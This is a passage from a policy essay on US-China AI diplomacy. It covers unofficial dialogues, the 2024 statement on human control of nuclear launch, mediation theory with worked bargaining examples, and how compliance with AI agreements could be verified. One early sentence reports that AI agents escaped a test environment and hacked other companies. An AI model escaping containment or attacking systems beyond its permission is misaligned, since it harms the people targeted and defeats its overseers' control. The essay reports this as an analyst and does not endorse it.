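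The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Siddiqui (2025) also describes as track two, bring together prominent scientists, who publish a signed statement after each meeting. The first meeting took place in Britain in October 2023, and others followed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. The Beijing statement of March 2024 set out "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, helping people design weapons of mass destruction, or carrying out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own. Guest and Williams note that some signatories came from Chinese companies.

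Scientists who sign a statement put their reputations behind it. Their signatures are also some evidence of Beijing's position, since a professor at a Chinese state university would be unlikely to sign a text that the government strongly opposed. But the statement does not bind the companies that build the systems. By the time of Kimmel's article, AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked other companies, which comes close to crossing the last of those red lines.

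Companies have held talks of their own. The *Financial Times* reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023, with the knowledge of the American, British and Chinese governments. The Chinese side included people from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions. These talks included people who knew how the most advanced models worked, but the public learned of them only months later, from the press.

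The Thailand meeting in May 2024 coincided with the two governments' first official talks on AI, in Geneva. The Americans hoped to finish the standards for testing military AI and investigating accidents, and planned to discuss chemical and biological weapons next. The dialogue on the digital economy combines private discussion with a public result. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) lists the delegates at the dialogue's eighth round, held off the record in Beijing, and sets out what they agreed on.

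| Dialogue | Participants | Known output |
|---|---|---|
| Brookings-Tsinghua, since 2019 | Security and AI experts, including former officials | Terminology reports, essays and an agreed view on nuclear decisions |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, since 2023 | Leading AI scientists and governance experts | A signed statement after each meeting |
| Company talks in Geneva, 2023 | Staff of three Western AI companies and Chinese experts | Press reports only |
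| Thailand meeting, 2024 | Former officials and technical experts | Draft standards for testing and accident investigation |
| Digital economy dialogue, eighth round in 2025 | Former officials, academics, think tanks and industry | A consensus text and a list of delegates |

Most of the evidence that these dialogues reduce misunderstanding comes from their participants. A convener could test the claim by asking each team, before and after a meeting, to predict the other's choices in a scenario. If the predictions did not improve, the participants would have learned less about each other than they thought.

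### The 2024 statement on nuclear decisions

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who led the American team in the Brookings dialogue, said two months later that the experts had agreed on this principle and were proud that the presidents had endorsed it. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helped pay for the dialogue, went further and attributed the progress to the experts' glossary.

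The experts did agree first. In April 2024, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported their common understanding that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The glossary is a less likely cause because the teams did not publish it until August, and its first six terms were about weapons and autonomy in general.

The experts did not need to persuade Washington, so any effect their dialogue had must have been in Beijing. Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks* reported that in June 2023, ten months before the Brookings article, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had already suggested requiring "a human in the loop" for nuclear weapons.

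Beijing had been moving in that direction, at least in public. In a March 2024 speech, China's ambassador to the United Nations called for human control of "relevant weapon systems" at all times, according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*. The experts had been talking for more than four years by then and could have influenced the speech, but China also had its own reasons to worry about automated weapons.

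In May 2024, after the experts had announced their agreement, Chinese officials rejected the American proposal on nuclear weapons in the first official talks, according to an account The Washington Times (2024) attributed to Tarun Chhabra, a White House official. The experts' agreement was therefore not enough to get the proposal accepted, but it may still have helped later, since a government can refuse a proposal to get something in return even when its own advisers have no objection to it.

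Sullivan emphasized official diplomacy. This was his own channel, and he has as much reason to credit it as Kahl has to credit the experts. In an essay carried by Arab News, he wrote that the short statement took more than a year to negotiate, because Beijing was skeptical of American proposals to reduce risk and agreeing to this one would separate it from Russia, which had opposed similar language elsewhere. In an interview broadcast by PBS, *Fmr National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China*, he said that he and his Chinese counterpart had prepared the proposal for official AI talks that the presidents adopted.

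Both could be right, since experts may have made AI familiar to officials, who may then have done the bargaining. One participant in the Thailand meeting told DefenseScoop that AI would probably not have been on the list of results from the 2023 Biden-Xi summit without track two, because officials needed to become comfortable with such a complicated subject before recommending it to their leaders. The participant was anonymous and had an interest in crediting track two, but the claim is modest and fits Sullivan's account.

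Even a strong effect would be difficult to detect in a single case. Suppose the dialogue raised the chance of a statement from 40 to 60 per cent and never prevented one. Out of 100 such cases, the leaders would issue a statement in 60, and in 40 of those they would have done so without the experts. The chance that a given statement depended on the dialogue would therefore be only one in three.

A draft that used the experts' wording would be stronger evidence, as would a Chinese official's account of how their discussions changed the government's position. Kahl and Forrest offered neither. Even with such evidence, we might not learn much about harder subjects. Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that nuclear launch is probably the only military decision that both governments would willingly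 keep AI out of.

### What experts might give away

The first risk Guest and Williams describe is that experts will help a rival build more powerful AI. Discussing safety research can do this even if nobody mentions weapons. For example, developers often train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, which makes the models less likely to misbehave but also more useful for whatever their owners want. Guest and Williams also cite research into how models work internally that seems to have helped developers build models that handle longer texts.

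The second risk is that experts will reveal how advanced their country's AI is. If a rival learns that a country has excellent AI defenses against cyberattacks, it can spend more on getting past them or choose another way to compete. The rival may also act more boldly once it knows more about what it faces. Governments sometimes disclose their capabilities on purpose to reassure or deter others, but an expert who says too much in an informal conversation takes away their choice of what to reveal.

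The subjects that Guest and Williams judge safer include published research, national regulation, when researchers should hold back dangerous results, and how to keep powerful models from spreading to other countries. They also recommend a few technical subjects where progress in safety is less likely to make individual systems more capable. One is how to prevent accidents when many AI systems interact, like the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading made US share prices collapse and recover within minutes. Another is how to detect when a system starts behaving abnormally.

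Their analysis leaves out spying, which is harder to control by choosing safe topics. The anonymous participant in the Thailand talks assumed that someone at every meeting was collecting information on the Americans, but did not mind, because the Americans wanted their message to reach the Chinese government and an intelligence report would get it there faster. However, the same spy would also report anything the Americans said unintentionally.

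The risk depends on what participants know as well as what they discuss. An academic who has never seen an unreleased model can neither reveal its abilities nor warn anyone about its failures. Company staff can do both, so talks like those in Geneva could be more useful and more dangerous than an academic conference. Companies could reduce the danger by agreeing in advance which models and incidents their staff may mention, but this would remove some of the candor that makes private talks worthwhile.

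### What former officials expect

People who have negotiated with Beijing seem less hopeful about AI talks than people in unofficial dialogues. Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six people who worked on track two dialogues or AI safety to rate twelve possible topics for an official dialogue. They scored each topic from 1 to 5 on how likely talks were to make meaningful progress and how much it mattered to reducing serious risks.

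Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable. But the former officials rated only two topics above 50 per cent for feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and saw the topics as more urgent. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, nuclear risk ranked near the top, along with three topics about misuse, including biological security.

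The poll is too small to measure the gap precisely. If one of the seven officials changed a score from 1 to 5, the group's average would rise by almost 0.6 points. Kimmel found the officials through his professional contacts and the others through his contacts and referrals, so neither group represents a wider population. The officials were all American, so they could only guess what Beijing would accept.

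It is believable that track two experts are more optimistic about dialogue than former officials, but the gap could have more than one cause. Former officials have seen political crises end unrelated talks, as when China suspended military and climate dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. They may have learned something from this that the experts have not. Alternatively, the experts may be more optimistic because people who consider dialogue hopeless are unlikely to join track two or stay in it for years.

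The topics that Kimmel's respondents favored are not always the safest to discuss. Guest and Williams think that a country that dwells on AI-designed biological weapons can arouse the same suspicion about its own systems as one that dwells on cyberattacks. Experts could begin with published research on these weapons, but a useful warning system would eventually require more than that.

Critics of these dialogues have a different worry, that talk will replace action. Kimmel notes that both governments may want to talk without acting. A dialogue can give them something to announce at a summit, make them look responsible or delay binding rules. McGuire thinks Beijing sees official AI talks mainly as a way to get access to American technology. Kimmel and McGuire are writing about governments, but unofficial talks could serve the purposes Kimmel describes even more easily, because nobody has to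 agree to anything.

Whether this does harm depends on what the governments would have done otherwise. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) points out that the two governments went more than two years after May 2024 without another official dialogue on AI. The experts kept meeting. Their meetings did harm if they gave either government an excuse to avoid official talks. If the governments would have stayed away anyway, the meetings at least preserved some contacts and shared vocabulary, with little downside. Troubled relations and a change of US administration could explain the gap even if the expert meetings played no part in it.

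Ryan Hass, who has spent seven years in the Brookings dialogue, said that some rounds seem to achieve nothing and others suddenly move forward. Even if he is right, participants could easily use this pattern to excuse any number of fruitless meetings. The standards from Shanahan's series offer a clearer test, because either military could adopt a rule to keep a faulty weapon out of service until it had found and fixed the cause of an accident. If neither does so after several years of briefings, participants will find it harder to argue that officials are using their work.

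## How mediation works and when it helps

Experts in an unofficial dialogue can sketch an agreement, but they have no authority to offer one. A mediator works with the governments themselves, which agree to let a third party help and remain free to reject its suggestions. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) cites a count in which third parties mediated 30 per cent of international crises between 1918 and 2001, and 46 per cent of those from 1990 on. But theorists disagree about what a mediator without power of its own can add when the two governments could talk directly.

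### What a third party can do

The simplest kind of mediator carries messages. In 1970 and 1971, when the United States and China had no diplomatic relations, Pakistan's president, Yahya Khan, passed messages between them that led to Kissinger's secret visit to Beijing. Other mediators also propose terms, as Pope John Paul II did in a dispute between Argentina and Chile over islands in the Beagle Channel. The most powerful mediators can also offer rewards or apply pressure. To secure the 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel, the United States promised both countries large amounts of aid and helped pay for air bases in Israel to replace the ones Israel was giving up in Sinai.

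Carrying messages is the most common of the three, according to *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay, 2010), presumably because few third parties have the power to reward or punish. No third state could easily use rewards or threats to bring the United States or China into an AI agreement, so a mediator between them would have to rely on messages and proposals.

A government that only hosts talks does less than any of these mediators. It provides rooms, security and perhaps a politically convenient place to meet. Switzerland hosted the first AI talks between American and Chinese officials in Geneva in 2024, but the two delegations negotiated directly with each other. A host becomes a mediator when it carries offers between the delegations or suggests terms, which requires both sides' consent.

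### From mandate to follow-up

The parties first give the mediator a mandate, which sets out the subject of the talks and what the mediator may do. Argentina and Chile, which had almost gone to war a few weeks earlier, asked the Pope to mediate in January 1979 and promised not to use force in the meantime. Settling the subject can be difficult. Ryan Hass, a Brookings scholar, said that the American and Chinese delegations arrived at the 2024 AI talks with different expectations about the agenda. A mediator would have had to find this out before arranging the talks.

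The mediator then asks each side separately what it needs, why, and what it would do without an agreement. The reasons can reveal alternatives. For example, a government that rejects foreign inspectors may be worried about only one building, and might accept inspections everywhere else.

If the parties refuse to meet, or only quarrel when they do, the mediator goes back and forth between them. In shuttle diplomacy the mediator travels between capitals, as Kissinger did in the Middle East after the 1973 war. In proximity talks the delegations stay in separate rooms or buildings nearby. The United Nations used this method in Geneva in the 1980s because Pakistan refused to meet the Afghan government. Mediators can leave out insults, explain odd phrases, or present ideas as their own so that neither government has to make the first concession.

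Many mediators then write a single draft, because when each side brings its own text, any change to a text looks like a defeat for the side that wrote it. The mediator asks both sides only what is wrong with the draft, revises it and asks again, until further changes would lose as much support from one side as they gain from the other. Each side then has to accept or reject the whole draft. At Camp David in September 1978, President Jimmy Carter's team went through 23 drafts in 13 days with the Egyptians and Israelis.

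The parties also need rules on disclosure. If the mediator may repeat nothing without permission, the parties can suggest concessions safely, but the mediator cannot explain a deadlock or name the obstructing government. This helps to explain why the public tends to blame the mediator, as Troitskiy noted. The Fletcher Russia and Eurasia Program gives the example of the August 2025 Alaska meeting, after which American leaders predicted a summit between Russia and Ukraine that the Kremlin soon ruled out for the near future.

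To protect the mediator, a mandate could allow it to announce who turned down the final draft. James Baker, the US secretary of state, used the threat of public blame to get reluctant governments to the Madrid peace conference of 1991, which he called leaving a dead cat on their doorstep. A mediator who carries out the threat may not be welcome again. Some governments, though, want a mediator partly to have someone to blame. The survey by Quek and Johnston suggested that a Chinese leader might find a compromise easier to defend if the United Nations had been involved.

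The parties agree on who will announce the deal first and in what words. They may still need the mediator after the announcement. Under the 1981 agreement between the United States and Iran, nearly $8 billion of Iranian money went into an account in the name of Algeria's central bank, and Iran could receive its share only once Algeria had certified that the American hostages had left. Neither government had to trust the other to act first. Even when the procedure is good, a party may be unwilling to settle. Chile accepted the Pope's proposal of December 1980, but Argentina's military government did not, and the two countries signed a treaty only in 1984, after that government had fallen.

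### Why a confidential answer may still be false

Suppose State A would allow at most 8 inspections of its AI facilities a year, and State B needs at least 5. Neither knows the other's limit. A mediator privately asks each state for its limit and proposes the midpoint. If both answer honestly, the mediator proposes 6.5 inspections a year, or 13 every two years, which is 1.5 a year better for each state than its limit.

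Either state can do better by misstating its limit. If A says it can accept at most 6 inspections and B is honest, the mediator proposes 5.5, which is 2.5 fewer than A's real limit. If B says it needs at least 7 and A is honest, the mediator proposes 7.5. But if A says 6 and B says 7, the mediator finds no number that satisfies both and ends the talks, even though both states could have accepted any number from 5 to 8.

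The mediator in this story never leaked anything, and confidentiality stops B from using A's honest answer against it. But that answer still counts against A under the mediator's formula, because the more inspections A admits it could accept, the more the mediator proposes. To get honest answers, the mediator has to change what a state gains by lying.

One way is for the mediator to choose the number before asking. For example, the mediator picks 6, asks each state privately whether it would agree if the other did, and reveals the answers only if both say yes. Neither state can change the number by lying, so neither has a reason to refuse a number it can accept. But the mediator may pick badly. If B needed at least 7, a proposal of 6 would fail even though 7 or 8 would have suited both. And if the states expect the mediator to propose another number after a refusal, they again have a reason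 to hold out.

Repeated visits by a mediator can also help because governments do not always know their own limits. *Shuttle Diplomacy* (Gottardi and Mezzetti, 2024) models a mediator who meets the parties privately in turn and helps each gradually discover what a settlement is worth to it. In the model, this procedure always lets them reach an efficient settlement, which a single round of mediation cannot guarantee. The model fits AI talks in which a defense ministry, a spy agency and a technology company have yet to work out how much harm an inspection would do. It is less useful when a government knows its limit and is hiding it.

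### Why a biased mediator may be more convincing

Kydd (2002) argued in *Which Side Are You On?* that neutrality can make a mediator impossible to believe, although many diplomats think a mediator should be neutral. The mediator in his model has some information of its own about how determined one party is, and has to decide what to tell the other.

In the inspection example, suppose A must choose between offering 5 inspections and offering 7. B would certainly accept 7. After investigating, the mediator thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that B would accept 5. An agreement is worth 10 to the mediator, however many inspections it includes. Advising A to offer 5 is worth 8 on average, and advising it to offer 7 is worth 10. The mediator will therefore say that B insists on 7, and would say so whatever the evidence, so A learns nothing from it.

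Suppose the mediator sympathizes with A and values each inspection that A avoids at 2. If B accepts 5, the mediator gets 14 instead of 10, so advising 5 is worth 11.2 on average and the mediator recommends it. If the evidence had shown only a 30 per cent chance that B would accept 5, that advice would be worth 4.2, and the mediator would recommend 7. A can believe the advice because it depends on the evidence. A mediator who sided with A too strongly would again be useless. If the mediator valued each avoided inspection at 20, advising 5 would be worth 15 even with a 30 per cent chance of success, so the mediator would never warn A that B might reject 5.

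Kydd compared two real warnings. In 1982, after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, tried to convince its leader, General Leopoldo Galtieri, that Britain would fight. Haig admitted in his memoirs that his sympathy was with the British. When Haig's envoy delivered the warning, Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." In 1999 a Russian envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, told the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to take the threat of a NATO ground invasion seriously, and Milosevic gave in. Russia sympathized with Serbia, so it had no reason to exaggerate the danger.

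The comparison fits the theory but doesn't isolate the mediator's effect. NATO had been bombing Serbia for more than two months when Milosevic gave in, whereas the British fleet was still on its way when Galtieri dismissed the warning. Milosevic therefore had more evidence of his enemy's resolve, regardless of who delivered the message.

Kydd also explained why a government might accept a mediator who favors its rival. NATO wanted the Serbs to believe that it would invade, and a Russian could persuade them better than an American. Even a government that is bluffing may accept such a mediator if refusing would suggest it had something to hide. By this reasoning, if Washington wants Beijing to believe a warning, it should not reject a mediator merely for being close to Beijing.

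A mediator's honest advice can make talks more likely to fail. If A was cautious and would have offered 7 without help, hearing from a trusted mediator that B would probably accept 5 leads A to bargain harder and adds a one-in-five risk that the talks fail. Kydd thought this would be uncommon, because disputes where one side is already prepared to concede a lot seldom need a mediator.

### When a mediator adds nothing

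Kydd's mediator starts out with independent information. Fey and Ramsay asked what happens if everything the mediator knows comes from the parties.

In an example that follows theirs, two states are dividing something worth 100. The first has a 40 per cent chance of winning a war, which would cost it 10. War would cost the second either 10 or 50, with equal probability, and only the second knows which. If the cost is 10, the second state will fight unless it gets at least 50. If the cost is 50, it will settle for 10. The first state can safely demand 50, or it can demand 90 and risk war. Demanding 90 is worth 60 to it on average, so it does that and accepts an even chance of war.

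A mediator could prevent the war by finding out what war would cost the second state and telling the first. But if war would cost the second state 50, it gets 10 by admitting this and 50 by claiming that the cost is only 10. It will therefore lie to a mediator who passes on the answer, just as it would lie to its rival. It can safely tell the truth to a mediator who keeps the answer secret and doesn't act on it, but then the first state learns nothing and still demands 90.

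Fey and Ramsay proved that this holds for a wide range of bargaining procedures. The possible outcomes are the same as in direct talks, however many times the mediator goes back and forth and whichever side the mediator favors. Their proof assumes that the states are uncertain about each other's resolve or costs of war, that the mediator has no independent source of information and cannot change the stakes, and that either state can reject any settlement. A mediator can still make communication possible by carrying messages when a government has no embassy in the rival's capital or cannot let voters see it talking to an enemy.

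Washington and Beijing have embassies and can telephone each other. By Fey and Ramsay's reasoning, a state that only passed on their messages about AI would add little, unless direct talks were politically impossible for one of them. A mediator with its own evidence could add more. During a crisis in 1990, Robert Gates, then the deputy US national security adviser, visited India and Pakistan. He told their leaders what American intelligence and war games showed about the consequences of a war, which neither government could have learned from the other.

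### How withholding part of the truth can help

Hörner and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion about a neutral mediator with no information of its own. In their model, the states are uncertain about each other's strength instead of each other's costs. This matters because how well a state would do in a war depends on its rival's strength but not on its rival's costs, which affect only how much the rival will concede. A strong state that is unsure whether its opponent is also strong therefore has a reason to settle for an equal share.

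Their formulas can be applied to a simple case in which two states dispute something worth 100 and a war would destroy 30 of it. Each state is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong state that fights a weak one takes all of the remaining 70, and two equally matched states get 35 each on average. The table compares the best result a mediator can achieve with the best result of a simple direct exchange in which both states tell the truth.

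| What the states report | Mediator's proposal | Result of direct talks |
|---|---|---|
| Both weak | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | 70–30 five times in eight, otherwise 50–50 | Always 70–30 |
| Both strong | 50–50 half the time; otherwise the mediator quits and they fight | 50–50 one time in five; otherwise they fight |
| Overall chance of peace | 87.5 per cent | 80 per cent |

The mediator's advantage comes from sometimes proposing 50–50 when one state is weak. A strong state that receives this proposal cannot tell whether its opponent is weak or strong. It accepts because fighting would also get it exactly 50 on average. In direct talks, it would know its opponent was weak and would insist on 70. Weak states therefore have less to lose by being honest with the mediator.

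Weak states would still lie if lying were safe, so the mediator must sometimes withdraw when both states claim to be strong. Under the rules in the table, a weak state gets about 44 on average whether it tells the truth or pretends to be strong. If the mediator always proposed a 50–50 split when both states claimed to be strong, a weak state would get about 56 by pretending.

The result therefore depends on the mediator being willing to let talks fail, even when one more proposal might prevent a war. Hörner and colleagues accept that without this commitment, their mediator may do no better than direct talks. Real mediators may find the commitment hard to keep, since a small country that has staked its prestige on brokering an agreement will want to try another draft.

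Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested the idea under conditions that removed this problem. Pairs of participants negotiated over a shared resource, either by messaging each other directly or through a computer programmed with the best mediation rules, which everyone knew. Participants were significantly more honest with the computer, particularly about being weak, but pairs who used it reached peaceful settlements no more often than pairs who messaged directly.

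One explanation is that the scheme tolerates very little lying. In the example above, a strong state offered 50 does equally well by accepting or fighting. If even a few weak states pretend to be strong, the strong state's opponent is more likely to be weak than the calculation assumed, so the strong state does better by fighting. The experiment's participants were not diplomats. Governments would have advisers to study the rules, and would be less sure than the participants that the mediator would follow them.

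Which theory applies to AI talks depends on what each government doesn't know. If Washington is unsure how much Beijing dislikes foreign inspectors, the problem resembles the one Fey and Ramsay studied. If Washington is unsure how good China's military AI is, the argument for partial disclosure is stronger, because China's capability affects Washington's own prospects in a conflict. Negotiators will usually be unsure about both.

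### What happened in past crises

Fey and Ramsay also looked for their result in data on 688 disputes, most of them after 1945, each divided into phases such as the periods before and after fighting. They compared phases of the same dispute with and without various kinds of outside help, to see which kinds were associated with the dispute ending. Only 1,008 of the 1,683 phases were usable in this comparison. The table converts their estimates into odds ratios, where 2 means the odds of the dispute ending were twice as high.

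| What the third party did | Estimate (standard error) | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraged direct talks, for example by providing a venue | 1.05 (0.39) | 2.9 (1.3 to 6.1) |
| Acted as a go-between before any fact-finding | 0.39 (0.46) | 1.5 (0.6 to 3.6) |
| Arbitrated or brought about negotiations | 0.68 (0.33) | 2.0 (1.0 to 3.8) |

They read this as support for their theory, since acting as a go-between had no statistically significant effect. But the interval for go-betweens is wide enough to include the estimates for the other two kinds of help, so the data cannot show that go-betweens do worse. The result for direct talks is clearer and suggests that a country may help even if it only offers a meeting place.

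Mediators seem to succeed more often when they know more about the parties. Fey and Ramsay report a study by Burcu Savun (2008) in which the predicted chance of success was 1.4 per cent for mediators with no independent information about the parties and 39.7 per cent for those with the most. Savun measured information by the mediator's embassies, trade and alliances with the two sides. Those ties also bring influence, so some of the difference may come from what the mediator could offer or threaten. *Third Party Knowledge and Success in Civil War Mediation* (2020) similarly found that diplomatic knowledge of the parties mattered in peace agreements from 1989 to 2005, though civil wars are very different from contests between two nuclear powers.

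Jonathan Wilkenfeld and colleagues ran a laboratory simulation of a border crisis between Ecuador and Peru with 212 American undergraduates. They found that mediators made agreement more likely, whether they just carried messages or could use rewards and punishments. Only mediators who could use rewards and punishments gave the participants better results overall.

Agreements reached under pressure from a mediator may not last. Kyle Beardsley and colleagues (2006) found in *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* that mediators who used rewards and pressure did most to produce formal agreements, while those who helped the parties communicate did most to reduce tension over the longer term. Beardsley later argued in *The Mediation Dilemma* (2011) that mediation often stops the fighting but leaves a fragile peace. A state may sign because a powerful mediator is paying it to, then lose interest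 when the money or attention stops. Hörner and colleagues quote an older version of this argument, that the parties to such a settlement comply with the mediator without changing what they want.

As with secret talks, selection makes all these comparisons uncertain, because mediators may take on the hardest cases or wait until both sides are exhausted and ready to settle. Fey and Ramsay compared phases of the same dispute, which controls for constant differences between disputes, such as the value of a piece of territory, but not for good timing.

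The evidence on lasting peace also applies imperfectly to AI. An AI agreement could fail for years before anyone noticed, whereas a broken ceasefire is soon obvious. The mediator's continuing role might therefore matter more than the deal it brokered.

### Who could mediate on AI

A mediator for the United States and China would need access to decision-makers in both capitals, enough technical skill to know when a proposal makes no sense, and the acceptance of both governments. No obvious candidate has all three.

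| Candidate | Access | Technical skill | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Good; long experience as a host and messenger | Strong universities, but no inside view of the leading models | Probably high, though its neutrality is open to challenge |
| Singapore | Good in both capitals | Strong for a small state | Fairly high, despite close defense ties with Washington |
| Oman | Proven with Washington and Tehran, less so with Beijing | Limited | Probably high, but for its discretion more than its knowledge of AI |
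| UN bodies | Formal access to all members | Uneven | Doubtful in Washington |
| Scientific panel | Weak unless governments appoint it | Highest | Depends on its members and what they would see |

Switzerland has represented American interests in Iran since 1980, which includes carrying messages between the two governments. But a state can quickly stop accepting an intermediary. After Switzerland adopted European sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused in 2022 to let the Swiss represent Ukrainian interests in Moscow, saying Switzerland was no longer neutral. Swiss restrictions on technology sales to China could lead Beijing to make the same objection.

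Singapore hosted Trump's first meeting with Kim Jong Un in 2018, and in 2025 it brought together scientists from several countries, including the United States and China, to agree on priorities for AI safety research. It therefore has some experience with both summits and AI. Oman's strength is secrecy, which it provided for American and Iranian negotiators in 2012 and 2013. For an AI agreement it would have to borrow experts, and each one would add to the number of people who knew about the talks.

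The United Nations has so far been more a host than a mediator between the United States and China. In 2026 its disarmament research institute held a conference in Geneva where R. David Edelman and Xiao Qian, from the American and Chinese sides of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, appeared on stage together. Edelman told Brookings that international organizations might struggle even more than national governments to keep up with AI. He also pointed out that intergovernmental bodies usually exclude companies, which build the most advanced systems. Trump's opposition to "globalist regulation" is another obstacle, although a UN official could carry messages between the two governments without regulating either of them.

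Scientists could supply the independent information that Fey and Ramsay's theory requires. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but limited it to non-military matters. A smaller panel that the two governments chose together could answer factual questions as they arose. In the inspection example, suppose the panel concluded that each inspection had a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden violation. Five inspections would then have an 83 per cent chance of finding it, six 88 per cent and eight 94 per cent. B might decide that the difference between five and six was not worth losing the agreement over. The panel would not need to ask B for its secret limit, so B would have no reason to lie about it.

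A panel of scientists cannot easily reach a head of government, so the two governments might pair it with a state that can. Switzerland or Singapore could carry the proposals while the panel checked their technical claims. The governments would have to decide what information the panel and the mediating state could each see. Spies would want a mediator's notes on how far both sides would go, because if one government learned that the other would settle for 5 inspections, it would not offer 6. The mediator could reduce this risk by asking only whether a given draft was acceptable and by deleting the answers when the talks ended.

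The AI dialogue that Trump and Xi announced in 2026 is directly between their governments, but they could bring in a mediator for one disputed point and keep negotiating everything else themselves. If they deadlocked over the number of inspections, for instance, they could ask the panel for an estimate and ask a third state to write a single draft.

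## How compliance with an AI agreement could be checked

A mediator might persuade two governments to agree to six inspections a year, but these would achieve little if inspectors could not tell a banned computation from a permitted one. Inspectors would need to look for different things depending on the rule. A limit on huge training runs concerns buildings, chips and electricity, which are hard to hide, while a ban on one piece of military software may concern something small enough to fit on a laptop.

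### What each rule would require

The table compares four rules that the United States and China might consider. The verifier could be the rival government or an international body.

| Rule | What the verifier has to establish | Main way to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | Where the chips are and how much training they did | Train on chips that nobody has declared |
| Ban on autonomous nuclear launch | That no system can order a launch without a human decision | Show inspectors one system and keep another |
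| Duty to test before release | That the tests took place in time, on the model that the company released | Test a different version, or use the model without releasing it |
| Duty to report incidents | That an incident happened, and who knew about it when | Keep quiet |

A cap on training compute limits how many arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use such caps as a stand-in for rules about safety itself, because the field does not yet understand AI safety well enough to write those rules. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, list four proposed agreements with strict caps between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would take 29 days to reach 10²⁵ operations, and 1,000 chips would reach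 10²⁴ in the same time, so a smaller data center is enough to break a lower cap.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's task into four questions: whether the chips did the work their owner declared, whether that work complied with the rule, whether the declared data centers did anything else, and whether the country has undeclared data centers. Even if a verifier could answer all four, a cap on training compute might not achieve its purpose. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that a developer can stay under the cap by training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, or by letting a finished model use more compute for each answer.

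A ban on autonomous nuclear launch needs different evidence from a ban on missiles, because software that passes on a launch order could run on an ordinary computer. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI with the missiles covered by the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range forces. The Soviet Union had two missiles that looked alike from outside, the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed. They carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring radiation. No instrument can similarly tell a banned launch program from an allowed one. A government could let observers watch an exercise in which an officer turns a key, but they would learn only about the system it chose to show them. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, rate the verifiability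 of detailed rules on AI weapons as "very limited" today and still only "limited" after five years of serious work.

A duty to test before release is easier to check because the public can see when a company releases a model. The verifier then needs proof that the company had tested that same model. But a company or military can use a model internally for months without releasing it, and a rule about release would not cover that use.

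Checking incident reports depends mostly on people, because records of compute would help only if the incident left a trace in them. A company may be the only witness to its own mistake, unless its system harms someone outside the company. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could require cloud companies and host governments to report violations on their computers or territory. If they failed to report a violation they should have noticed, the verifier could treat their silence as a sign of complicity. This approach would also work for incidents, but only after someone else had discovered them.

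### Why "intent" resists verification

Governments can also agree to a rule that no instrument or inspector could check. During Xi's 2015 state visit, the United States and China promised not to conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets through computer networks "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". Kimmel calls the promise short-lived and unenforceable, and argues that neither side trusts the other to judge intent.

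Suppose American investigators trace the theft of jet-engine designs to a Chinese military unit, which is difficult in itself. Beijing can reply that it wanted the designs for its air force, which the promise does not forbid. To prove a violation, the investigators would have to show that the unit meant to help a manufacturer. The best evidence would be an order or a recorded conversation, which they could not publish without exposing how they got it. If the designs later appeared in a Chinese airliner, Beijing could say that somebody had passed them on after the theft.

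A ban on all theft from foreign companies would have been easier to check, but it would have covered spying for military purposes, which neither government was likely to give up. The reference to intent let them agree without giving up such spying, but made violations almost impossible to prove.

An AI agreement could easily repeat this mistake. A ban on models "intended for" cyberattacks would cause the same argument, because a model that finds flaws in software helps both attackers and the people who repair the flaws. A verifier could more easily check whether a model can carry out a particular attack in a test. But Baker and colleagues warn that even after a verifier confirms that a model scored below some limit, somebody still has to work out whether models below that limit are safe.

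### Satellites and intelligence

Governments already watch each other with satellites and spies, without needing an agreement. Large data centers are easy to spot because they need so much cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite images reliably reveal sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Such a site can fit in a building of 2,000 square meters, and a row of tall cooling towers looks unusual beside a building that small. Smaller sites are harder to spot. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter container.

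The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open-source analysis, in which a computer program recognized every site in its sample above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They can also check electricity records for the steady day-and-night power use of data centers, but cryptocurrency mines and large cold stores show the same pattern, and a rival's power companies would have to hand over the records.

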